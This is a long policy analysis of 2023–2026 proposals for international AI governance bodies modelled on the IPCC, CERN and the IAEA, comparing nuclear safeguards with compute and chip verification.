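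Lazar and colleagues also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such systems at all. OpenAI's founders had suggested that the public should help decide how powerful AI behaves, but had not raised the possibility that the public might reject it.

Hassabis told The Guardian that he and others had signed "to give credibility to that being a reasonable thing to discuss". The 22-word statement mentions only the danger, but Hassabis also said that AI could be one of the most beneficial technologies ever invented. If credibility was the aim, the statement worked fairly well. Lila Ibrahim, another Google DeepMind executive who signed, still stood by the statement in August 2026, when she told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess.

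### Hassabis: an IPCC, then a CERN, then perhaps an IAEA

Hassabis set out a plan in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, quoted him as wanting to start with "something like the IPCC", a scientific agreement with regular reports. He would eventually like "a Cern for AI safety", and after that "maybe" there would "one day" be an equivalent of the IAEA that "actually audits these things".

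OpenAI's founders first proposed an inspectorate, then described what companies could do in the meantime. Hassabis instead started with the body that would require the least of companies, and he hedged more about each later stage. The first stage would only require lab leaders to let scientists read and write about their industry. Inspections would come in the last stage, if it happened.

Hassabis's "Cern for AI safety" was also narrower than the joint project OpenAI had suggested, in which major governments would absorb many of the existing efforts to build frontier AI. The laboratory he proposed would study how to make AI safe, and Google DeepMind could keep building Gemini, its next model.

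He said that none of the analogies was "directly applicable" to AI. He also imagined a safety mark for models, like the Kitemark that British manufacturers put on tested products, which a model might earn by passing 1,000 or even 10,000 tests. He did not say who would award it or what would happen to a model that failed.

Hassabis proposed starting with a body like the IPCC, the climate panel, which is a strange precedent because he also complained that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and said "we can't afford the same delay with AI." The IPCC produced its first report within two years, but its reviews are now much slower, and governments have had its findings since 1990 and still acted too slowly in Hassabis's view. His best defense is that agreeing on the science makes later, stronger agreements possible. But he described his three stages as a sequence, and they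 would have to overlap if the risky systems were only a few generations away. By July 2026 he was asking for a US-led watchdog that could coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### Four designs from DeepMind's researchers

Three months before Hassabis's interview, the July paper by Ho and colleagues examined much the same options in far more detail. Three of its eleven authors, including Ho, worked at Hassabis's own company, Google DeepMind. Others included Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and universities. They wrote as researchers and did not commit any company to anything. They described four institutions and were unusually open about why each might fail.

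**A Commission on Frontier AI** would do for AI what the IPCc does for climate. But the IPCC has an established science to summarize. For its most recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers, and nothing comparable existed on the risks of advanced AI. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, those experts would have no robust discipline to shield them from political pressure. The authors suggested that a commission could organize conferences and publish research agendas to get the missing research started. But they doubted that it could build a consensus, especially if it tried to represent every region, and thought that smaller, less official panels might keep up better. Hassabis wanted to start with this institution.

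**An Advanced AI Governance Organization** would write standards, help countries to adopt them and possibly check that they had. The authors laid out a range of ways to check:

- States report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement.
- The organization examines whether a country has adopted good rules and enforces them. The International Civil Aviation Organization does this for air safety.
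- Inspectors find and visit large data centers, partly as the IAEA visits nuclear sites.

More intrusive checks make it harder to get states to agree. The paper suggested two ways to persuade them. Countries could refuse to import AI from places that the organization had not certified, just as they keep out aircraft from places without the aviation body's approval. Or access to chips and models could be limited to members. Altman described similar leverage to the Senate, but with Washington setting the conditions instead of an international body.

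The weakness they took most seriously was speed. Committees write international standards slowly, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago is soon both outdated and widely available. In a footnote they cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a run costs C₀ today, the same performance will cost, after t years:

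C(t) = C₀ × 10^(−t/2)

So a model that costs $100 million to train (an illustrative figure) would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. If an organization spent four years negotiating its first standard, the models it was meant to control would cost a hundredth as much to train by the time it began work. A small club of like-minded states could move faster, but the authors warned that this would make it harder to bring in other countries later. They thought that monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, but that rival powers might share an interest in safety.

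**A Frontier AI Collaborative** was not something the lab leaders were talking about that year. It would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or builds advanced AI and shares it with countries that could not otherwise get it, modeled on Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries. Access could also be a reward for states that accept safety rules. The paper gives two reasons for doubt. People in poor countries face much more basic problems than lack of access to AI, such as a lack of education and infrastructure, so the money might do more good elsewhere. Sharing powerful general-purpose AI widely also spreads its potential for harm. This risk is greatest for the systems that would be most useful for defense, since an AI that can find and fix holes in a power grid's software can also exploit them.

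**An AI Safety Project** would resemble CERN or ITER, the international fusion experiment, with its own engineers, large computing resources and access to the labs' models. It is nearly the same as Hassabis's second stage. Labs might not hand over such valuable models, and visitors with access could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. According to the paper, outsiders can do some research, such as testing for dangerous abilities, through the same interface customers use. Studying a model's inner workings requires the model itself, though an older one may be enough.

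They also worried that the project would pull safety researchers out of the labs, where they can see new systems being built. This objection is convenient for the two labs that employed them, but it may also be true. As a remedy, they proposed letting researchers hold posts at both the project and a lab.

### An IPCC for AI, without the diplomats

Suleyman wanted only a panel for the time being. He and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made the case in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published in the Financial Times on 19 October (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023). They argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI was and where it was going, and should get one before they "charge head first into over-regulating". They asked for a body that would tell governments what models existed, what those models could do and where they might be in three years. They called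 it an "above all achievable" next step.

A fuller version followed on 27 October, in time for the Bletchley summit, and this time Amodei was also an author. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a panel that would regularly assess AI's abilities and risks, estimate when technical milestones might arrive, and track possible remedies. The panel would have experts from around the world and funding secure enough to make it independent, but it should avoid acquiring any power to regulate or make policy. The other authors included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND.

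Ho and colleagues had already identified the main problem, a shortage of research to assess. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel, like the IPCC, to do no primary research. A week later, the larger group allowed it to help produce measurements where none existed. This is a sensible concession, but it brings the panel closer to doing research.

Companies held much of the evidence, and the panel could not compel them to share it. Its designers therefore promised to respect the companies' intellectual property and hoped that they would feel comfortable reporting to a body they trusted. If a company refused, the panel would rely on public information. It is doubtful that trust would have been enough, since OpenAI had withheld the basic details of GPT-4 that March. Two of the designers ran companies whose models the panel would assess, but the proposal contains no offer from them to share their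 own companies' information first.

Suleyman and Schmidt departed from the IPCC model by proposing that computer scientists staff and lead the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats". That would remove the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments, which is slow but commits them to the findings. The panel could report much faster, but ministers could ignore it much more easily. Suleyman and colleagues listed broad international buy-in among the questions for further discussion. British officials liked the idea but reportedly thought the panel should come under the UN, which would have given diplomats a role again.

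### Amodei's tests

Amodei asked for more when he spoke to American lawmakers. On 25 July 2023 he appeared before the same Senate subcommittee as Altman, with Bengio and Russell beside him. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, began with the speed of progress. The power of an AI system, he wrote, is roughly the product of three things:

power ≈ number of chips × speed of each chip × efficiency of the algorithms

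He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates would make a system about 6 to 20 times as powerful after one year and about 30 to 400 times as powerful after two.

This measures what goes into a model, and GPT-4's uneven exam results show that a model's abilities don't always improve in step with its inputs. Still, it gives an idea of how severe OpenAI's proposed limit on annual growth might have been. If an authority had let power, in Amodei's sense, double each year, the best permitted model after two years would have been 4 times as powerful as the best model at the start, and 8 to 100 times less powerful than the trend implied.

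Amodei considered extinction a long-term risk. He called it "at least potentially real" and mentioned that he had signed the statement, but thought lawmakers would do best to approach it indirectly, by practicing on nearer dangers. He most wanted them to think about the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon within two to three years. Anthropic had spent six months studying this with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and current models could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that within two to three years they might fill in all of them unless someone put safeguards in place. Because the details were sensitive, he only outlined the findings and offered senators a private briefing, so the public could not check his extrapolation.

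He made three recommendations. The United States should protect the supply chain against theft and hostile buyers. This covers everything from the machines that make chips to the finished models on companies' servers. New models should have to pass safety tests during training and again before release. The government should also fund research on testing, because the science was at an early stage.

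The capability threshold in Altman's proposal can't settle whether to allow training in the first place. Testing at checkpoints during training partly solves this problem, because a lab could find a dangerous ability when the model is half-trained and stop training.

A law that forbids the release of any model that fails a test has much the same effect as licensing, though Amodei did not use the word "license" in his written testimony. He was also blunter than Altman about the consequences. Given how hard AI systems were to control, he wrote, rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and this "may be a necessary outcome". He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the overseer, but NIST is good at measurement and does not normally regulate anyone. It would have needed new powers to hold back a product worth billions of dollars.

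In his testimony, Amodei proposed no international body. He gave three answers to the question of why he was building something so dangerous: the benefits were enormous, the best defenses against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, and if Americans gave the technology up they would hand it to "adversaries who do not share our values". He argued that controls on the supply chain would preserve America's lead, which would give it room to be strict with its own companies. OpenAI's founders had expressed the same fear of a race in their post, but they concluded that the leading developers should agree to limit the pace, while Amodei concluded that one country should get far enough ahead to be able to slow down. He may have thought the two approaches compatible, since he endorsed the international panel three months later, but a panel without powers could not have slowed an adversary down.

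His cofounder Jack Clark had addressed the UN Security Council a week earlier, on 18 July, at its first meeting on AI. Clark said that governments could not leave the development of powerful AI to companies alone and needed to be able to test the systems themselves, but he did not ask for an international body. He argued that regulation could do little until people could reliably measure what a model does.

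### The split over licensing

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal opened Amodei's hearing with a list of rules on which he saw agreement forming between the political parties. At the top was a licensing regime for companies doing high-risk AI work. The AI companies had not reached similar agreement.

In late May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a new agency to license the most capable models. He also wanted licenses for the large data centers that run them. Microsoft had such data centers and had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so it could expect to qualify for licenses.

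Google disagreed, telling the US Commerce Department in June that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field, with technical guidance from NIST. This was close to IBM's position at the May hearing. Executives from Google and Microsoft had signed the same sentence about extinction a few weeks before, but it left open a major question in Washington, whether AI needed a new regulator, and their companies took opposite sides on it.

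Meta's leaders doubted that the danger was real. LeCun thought fears of AI taking over the world were ridiculous, and Nick Clegg, who ran the company's global affairs, said in July that current models were in many ways quite stupid. Meta had a commercial reason for its doubts, as Microsoft had for its enthusiasm. Meta was then releasing its Llama 2 model for others to download and modify, and a license that the government can withdraw makes little sense for a model that thousands of people already have on their own computers. Hawley, who was suspicious of all the companies, said at Amodei's hearing that the true nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI.

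Musk had asked for a regulator for years. In April he described one that would first seek insight into AI, then consult the industry, and only then propose rules. By the autumn he had his own AI company and was talking about a "referee". At Bletchley he said that a third party should be able to watch what the leading companies, which could include his own, were doing and raise the alarm, but he did not say who would appoint it.

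### The proposals side by side

Everyone who asked for real powers, except Amodei and Microsoft, deferred them to an unspecified date, and nobody gave a number for the threshold. The bodies that could have started work in 2023 had no authority over labs. None of the lab leaders said which countries would have to join an international body before it could begin.

| Proposal | Function | Powers | Threshold | Members | Timing |
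|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, May | Coordinate developers; oversee superintelligence efforts | Inspect, audit, test, limit release, set security levels | High capability or computing resources; no figure | No countries named | "Eventually", after voluntary and national steps |
| Microsoft, May | License models and data centers | Grant and refuse licenses | The most capable models; no figure | United States | As soon as Congress acts |
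| Ho and colleagues, July: Commission | Assess evidence | None over companies | Advanced general-purpose AI | Broad, with scientists in the majority in working groups | No date |
| Ho and colleagues, July: Governance Organization | Set standards and help states adopt them | Possibly monitoring, up to inspections | Models with serious global risks; no figure | Ideally all countries; perhaps frontier states first | No date; strict monitoring much later |
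| Ho and colleagues, July: Collaborative | Share access to advanced AI | Control over its own models | None | Possibly only states that accept safety rules | No date |
| Ho and colleagues, July: Safety Project | Research safety | None; access to models by agreement | None | Probably led by the US, Britain and labs, then broader | No date |
| Amodei, July | Test and audit models | Block the release of models that fail | New and more powerful models; no figure | United States | At once, for dangers two to three years away |
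| Hassabis, October | Report, then research, then audit | None until the last stage | None | International; no countries named | Panel now, laboratory "eventually", audits "one day" |
| Suleyman and colleagues, October | Assess AI's abilities and risks | None, by design | None | Experts from around the world | Now, starting with fact-finding |
| Musk, autumn | Watch the leading companies | Raise the alarm | Leading companies | Unclear | Now |

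## Could an agency modelled on the IAEA work for AI?

Lab leaders who called for an agency with inspectors usually cited the IAEA, and critics attacked the comparison within weeks. A similar agency could probably monitor very large training runs, as long as the United States and China both let it in. It could do little about a model that someone had already trained and copied. It would also have to look for smaller data centers over time, because the same abilities would take less computation.

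### How nuclear safeguards work

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied the agency's checks, which it calls safeguards, to see what a treaty on AI could borrow. For a country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they work roughly like this:

1. The country promises never to make nuclear weapons and signs an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to the agency's checks.
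2. It declares where the material is and how much there is. It also hands over the floor plans of its nuclear plants and makes the operators keep accounts.
3. The agency checks that the accounts balance.
4. Inspectors visit the plants to check that the accounts are true.
5. If something doesn't add up, the agency asks for an explanation, counts again or requests wider access.
6. If that fails, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council.

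The accounting resembles stocktaking in a shop. For each area of a plant, the amount of missing material is:

U = B + R − S − E

Here B is the stock at the start of the period, R is what the area received, S is what it sent out and E is the stock at the end. Measurements are never perfect, so U is rarely exactly zero. The agency looks for losses as large as a "significant quantity", its estimate of the amount needed for one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, though critics think a bomb could be made with much less.

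Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras keep watch between visits. Nobody can measure every container precisely, so inspectors choose some at random. If a country has tampered with a fraction f of its containers and inspectors test n of them, their chance of finding at least one is about:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the country has tampered with one container in twenty, inspectors who test 45 containers have a 90% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. The IAEA aims for roughly that chance with the most sensitive material. Its inspectors visit every month, three months or year, depending on how quickly a thief could turn the material into a weapon.

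In principle, the IAEA can report a country just because it can't confirm that the country is complying, without proving that it is building a bomb. In practice, the agency tends to wait for clearer evidence. Once it reports a country, governments decide what to do. The first inspections in North Korea showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The inspectors had done their job, but the diplomacy that followed failed, and North Korea left the treaty and built the bomb.

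### Forty years to stronger inspections

The agency has a very good record at declared plants. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under one of these agreements. But Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all built secret nuclear facilities while under such agreements, and the agency did not notice. It had very little power to inspect sites that a country had not declared.

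Iraq nearly made a bomb this way, and in the early 1990s the discovery persuaded governments to strengthen the rules. The agency adopted a model "Additional Protocol" on 15 May 1997, according to the Arms Control Association, forty years after it was founded. Countries that accept the protocol have to declare much more, including research and the manufacture of nuclear equipment. Inspectors can arrive at short notice and, with some qualifications, take samples at any location, because a tiny particle of uranium on a wall can reveal a secret plant. The agency still relies mostly on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look.

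Countries can refuse the protocol, and many have. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements but 137 of those had the protocol too, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For just 75 of those 137 states, the agency was confident that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

The treaty also makes an exception for the countries with the most dangerous material. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons and choose which civilian plants to open to inspectors, each under a "voluntary offer" agreement (IAEA, 2015). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

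### The same steps for AI

An AI treaty copied from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would exempt the United States and China, the countries that matter most. The leading labs are American and their closest rivals are Chinese, so the two governments would be in the position of the recognized nuclear powers.

The treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles are therefore a better precedent. The first, in the 1970s, relied on satellites to check compliance, because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. From 1987 the two sides told each other where their missiles were, and each carried out a yearly quota of inspections in the other's territory. Baker found only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with extensive inspections. The United States made that allegation, about a Russian missile, 26 years after the relevant treaty took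 effect.

| Step | Nuclear material | AI | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Make no weapons; accept inspections | Train no model above a threshold without meeting agreed conditions | The United States and China both have to accept it |
| Declaration | Plants and material | Data centers, chips and large training runs | Many chips have no known owner |
| Accounting | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips, and the operations they perform | The same chips do permitted and forbidden work |
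| Inspection | Weighing, sampling, seals, cameras | Serial numbers, chip logs, power meters, repeated training runs | Several of the tools do not exist yet |
| Search for secret sites | Intelligence tips, traces on surfaces | Satellites, power use, whistleblowers | Small data centers look like ordinary buildings |
| Punishment | Referral to the Security Council | Referral, or loss of access to chips and markets | The United States and China can veto Council action |

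Of these, accounting and inspection are the least obvious to apply to AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they can't tell from a chip's weight what it has been used for, and the same chip can serve customers one week and help train a banned model the next. Two months before OpenAI's post, Shavit (2023) suggested a way around this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of whatever part of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was in the chip's memory. The chip's owner would have to keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the owner would have to match each saved copy to a recorded run. The two sides would then repeat parts of the training to check that the recorded run produces those weights. The countries that make the chips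 would track them so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

### How many chips a threshold means

Suppose that the agency has to inspect any training run of 10^26 operations or more, the figure in Biden's executive order of October 2023. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed is:

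N = C / (r × t) = 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

where C is the total number of operations, r is the useful speed of one chip and t is the length of the run in seconds.

It is hard to hide 29,000 of these chips. They need roughly 30 megawatts of power and a lot of cooling equipment, which makes data centers recognizable in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s.

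If the computation needed for the same abilities falls tenfold, the run takes 2,900 chips and about 3 megawatts, well below that limit. Estimates differ on how soon this will happen. The two-year figure that Ho and colleagues cited is for cost, so it includes gains from better chips. Amodei's estimate for algorithms alone implies a tenfold fall in a little over three years. Both estimates date from 2023, and if progress has been faster since then, the numbers below fall sooner.

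| Years after the treaty starts | Chips needed, falling tenfold every two years | Chips needed, halving every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,150 | 14,500 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 7,200 |
| 4 | 290 | 1,800 |

The run falls below the satellites' limit after 11 months on the faster estimate and about a year and a half on the slower one. A cheat doesn't have to wait for better algorithms, because spreading the original run over 300 days instead of 100 cuts the number of chips to about 9,600.

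Checking chips that the agency already knows about is much easier. Suppose a company declares a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a banned run. By the same sampling formula as for nuclear containers, inspectors who examine 79 chips at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 29,000. If the banned run uses only 2,900 chips, they have to examine about 800 for the same chance, which is still manageable. This assumes the chips keep accurate logs and the company has declared all its chips.

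The second assumption becomes less realistic the longer governments wait. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips that governments might be unable to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten used a count of 20.2 million chips from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI has identified the data centers that house 15% of them and knows which company owns most of the rest. But between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, and 300,000 would be enough for ten runs of the size above. If a treaty tracked every new chip, governments would have to search only once for the existing ones, and that search would have been far smaller in 2023.

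### Models that anyone can copy

Critics in 2023 doubted that an agency could control AI by controlling physical objects. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, an article for the London policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) pointed out that nuclear bombs need special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can find. They argued that AI is hard or impossible to contain because it is essentially software.

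Chips leave no residue for inspectors to find, but frontier AI does have a physical bottleneck. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips. Even Klyman and Piliero, who thought AI and nuclear technology more different than alike, accepted in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that chips limit who can train a leading model much as enriched uranium limits who can build a bomb.

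The objection is much stronger once a model exists. Moving a reactor or a hall of centrifuges across a border is hard to hide, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in secret. Klyman and Piliero added that it is easy and cheap to remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training. Shavit conceded most of this. He wrote that people could run a copied model on ordinary consumer chips, and stopping them would mean policing everyone's personal computers, which he considered unacceptable. His system only controls how the most dangerous models are made.

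An agency would therefore have to act before a model was released or stolen. It would need to inspect a lab's defenses against theft as closely as its training runs, and be able to stop the lab from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Inspecting the chips would achieve little without these powers. The authority that OpenAI's founders proposed would have powers over both security and deployment.

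### Danger without a unit

Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. That month, Stewart argued in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) that states act together against a threat only once they agree that it is real. Nuclear history supports this. The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima, and serious negotiations on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons began only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But this is an objection to the timing, and it doesn't show that the agency would fail if governments did agree.

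A deeper problem is measurement, because AI has no equivalent of the 8 kg plutonium threshold that nuclear inspectors use. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and AI has no comparable way to detect harm before it happens. There is also no clear line between civil and military AI. Klyman and Piliero gave the example of a system that helps chemists find new drugs and could equally help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

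The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, but an inspector can measure how enriched the uranium is. For AI, researchers mostly fall back on counting computing operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that states might ideally approve each model based on a detailed argument that it is safe. People understand AI safety too poorly for that, so the report uses a compute threshold as a stand-in.

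An agency could perfectly enforce a limit on a proxy for danger and still miss the danger itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point. Inspectors might confirm that a model used fewer than a set number of operations, or scored below a set mark on a test, without anyone knowing whether the rule keeps people safe. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, and better inspections would not resolve it.

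### Private owners, and a design that certifies countries

In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. They concluded that governments do not control AI the way they control bombs.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the IAEA already deals with commercial nuclear plants through their governments. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, took this further. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. It would work in four steps:

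1. States agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the companies.
3. The organization checks whether the country's rules and supervision are good enough, and certifies it if they are.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell them chips.

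Enforcing these trade bans could be a condition of certification, so a country that quietly kept trading with an uncertified partner would risk losing its own certificate. International sanctions normally fail when each government waits for others to act, but under this scheme governments would have to cooperate with one another to avoid enforcing the rules.

The design proposed by Trager and colleagues keeps foreign inspectors away from the labs, which may appeal to the countries that have them. But it means trusting Washington to supervise American labs and Beijing to supervise Chinese ones, when each government wants its own labs to win. The trade ban also works best against small countries. By 2026 so many goods depended on American or Chinese AI at some stage of their production that refusing them all would have hurt the countries imposing the ban at least as much as the country they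 were punishing. The proposal would start with a small group of states and add others later, and it excludes military AI.

Other critics of the nuclear model wanted something lighter. Afina and Lewis preferred national rules like those for new medicines, plus an international scientific panel like the IPCC. Klyman and Piliero wanted agreements about behavior. They suggested, for example, that states could warn each other before large training runs, as the American and Soviet navies agreed to give notice of dangerous maneuvers. Such warnings are much easier to agree on than inspections, but they wouldn't prevent a state from going ahead with a training run.

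### Cheating and secrets

A government that limits its own labs while a rival secretly presses on may lose a great deal. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats unnoticed and loses L if someone catches it, and that the chance of detection is p. Cheating is a bad bet only if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

With a 90% chance of detection, the IAEA's standard, a punishment must be at least a ninth as large as the gain from cheating to deter it. With a 50% chance, it must be at least as large as the gain. If the prize is superintelligence, no likely punishment may be large enough, and the United States and China could each veto any that the Security Council proposed. An agency would then have to detect the cheating early enough for others to stop the training run or catch up.

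The outlook is worse without inspections. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspections, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed such weapons until defectors exposed it.

Speed is another difference from the nuclear case. The IAEA can visit some plants once a year because a bomb takes time to make. Miles Brundage, whom OpenAI's founders had thanked in their post, warned that some dangerous steps in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he stressed that nobody knows yet, and that the most dangerous activities might take months. If they take only hours, yearly visits would be useless and the agency would need instruments that monitor continuously.

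The last objection is that inspectors could leak or steal secrets, and permanent instruments in a lab make it more serious. The nuclear record is reassuring. The IAEA has handled a huge amount of confidential information since 1970, and Baker cites the agency's own statement that it knows of no substantiated leak. Inspected countries escort the inspectors and examine their equipment. Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear missiles were.

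Nuclear accounts only list how much material a plant holds, whereas a lab's weights are the product itself, and a thief who copied them would have the model. Shavit's scheme is meant to avoid this risk by showing inspectors only a digital fingerprint of the weights and the training record. Inspectors could use the fingerprint to check that two files match without seeing their contents. If this works, an AI inspector could learn less about a lab than a nuclear inspector learns about a power plant. Shavit called the scheme an outline with unsolved problems, and important parts were still unsolved in 2026.

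### What inspectors could use in 2026

By 2025 the research had become much more practical. Baker, by then at RAND, and his colleagues described six separate ways to check large-scale computing. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices: taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage.

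With the power meters, inspectors could use the stocktaking method again. Inspectors would estimate a data center's total computing from its electricity use, subtract what the owner has declared, and ask about the difference. Each of these methods could in principle work alone, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once.

Governments could start with the methods that rely on people, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state whose staff keep its secrets. The chip features and attached devices would be more informative, but a determined state could probably get round them until engineers make substantial progress. Plain visits to data centers are already possible, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

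Fake hardware can deceive inspectors who check only labels. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how the scheme allegedly used dummy servers that did not work, but had the right labels and serial numbers, to stand in for machines already sent abroad. Running a calculation on the servers would have exposed them. Nuclear inspectors use radiation detectors for much the same reason.

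Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the threshold falls, the first part of an agreement to fail will be the search for hidden data centers. They think an agency could still watch chips inside monitored data centers, cutting the power if all else fails, and track new chips from the factory, since there are so few factories. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly concludes that inspectors would very likely know about large clusters but might miss small secret ones.

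This is encouraging, but the analysis covers only what is technically possible. An engineer could easily cut the power to a data center, but a government would find it very hard to order this when millions of customers rely on it. The analysis also leaves out consumer chips, which matter more as the threshold falls.

The tools most like the IAEA's also require an agency with similar powers to exist first. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. She rated a public database of news, shipping records and company announcements as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She rated full lists of the hardware in each data center as low in feasibility, because no body has the power to demand them.

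Few governments were trying to create such an agency. Foreign Policy (2023) had said that setting one up fast enough to keep pace with AI was likely a "pipe dream". Chatham House (2026) considered coordination nearly impossible under current conditions, and advised states and companies to prepare for a crisis that might change those conditions. Baker had drawn a similar lesson from Iraq and the Cuban Missile Crisis. He recommended building a small, incomplete system early, with the legal authority to expand, so that governments could close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. Governments would still need devices that work. In 2025, Baker and his colleagues were asking for funding, pilot projects and sabotage attempts to test whether their own devices did.

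## What did governments do with the proposals?

By December 2026 governments had set up a scientific panel much like the one Suleyman and Amodei had asked for, and a UN forum where every country can discuss AI. They had not created an international inspectorate, and Congress had not passed a law requiring licenses for frontier models. Companies partly made up for this with public, voluntary commitments that no law enforces, and they have kept some of them.

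### The UN considers an agency

On 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's founders published their post, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of an AI watchdog like the IAEA, according to Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). He pointed out that only member states could create one.

Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July. Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) said "No outcome is anticipated" and listed Hassabis as a speaker, but Clark spoke for the labs instead. Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, reported that the possible models were the IAEA, the IPCC and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These three bodies have very different powers. In the official summary, the United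 Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres describes an entity that would gather expertise and support research, and he does not mention inspectors.

Mozambique wanted an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor AI, but China and Russia were less enthusiastic. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted international norms loose enough for each country to write its own rules. He also accused unnamed developed countries of building "exclusive small clubs" to hold others back, as KTVZ reported. Altman's idea of setting global standards through America's influence over the chip supply relied on the kind of leverage Zhang was complaining about. Russia's ambassador questioned whether AI was the Security Council's business at all, according to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways*.

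Guterres then appointed a UN advisory body of 39 experts from 33 countries, which started work on 26 October 2023. Its terms of reference included considering a new international agency. The body decided against recommending one for the time being in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024. The experts reasoned that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organization. They proposed lighter measures instead, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office inside the UN.

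The experts also thought the nuclear comparison had limits, because the IAEA's bargain dealt with weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and they expected AI weapons to be neither.

The United Nations report is less settled on this than its recommendation suggests. Its authors warned that AI moves so fast that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, their response may come too late. They listed developments that could justify starting formal talks on an agency:

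- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- systems in use that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of superintelligence.

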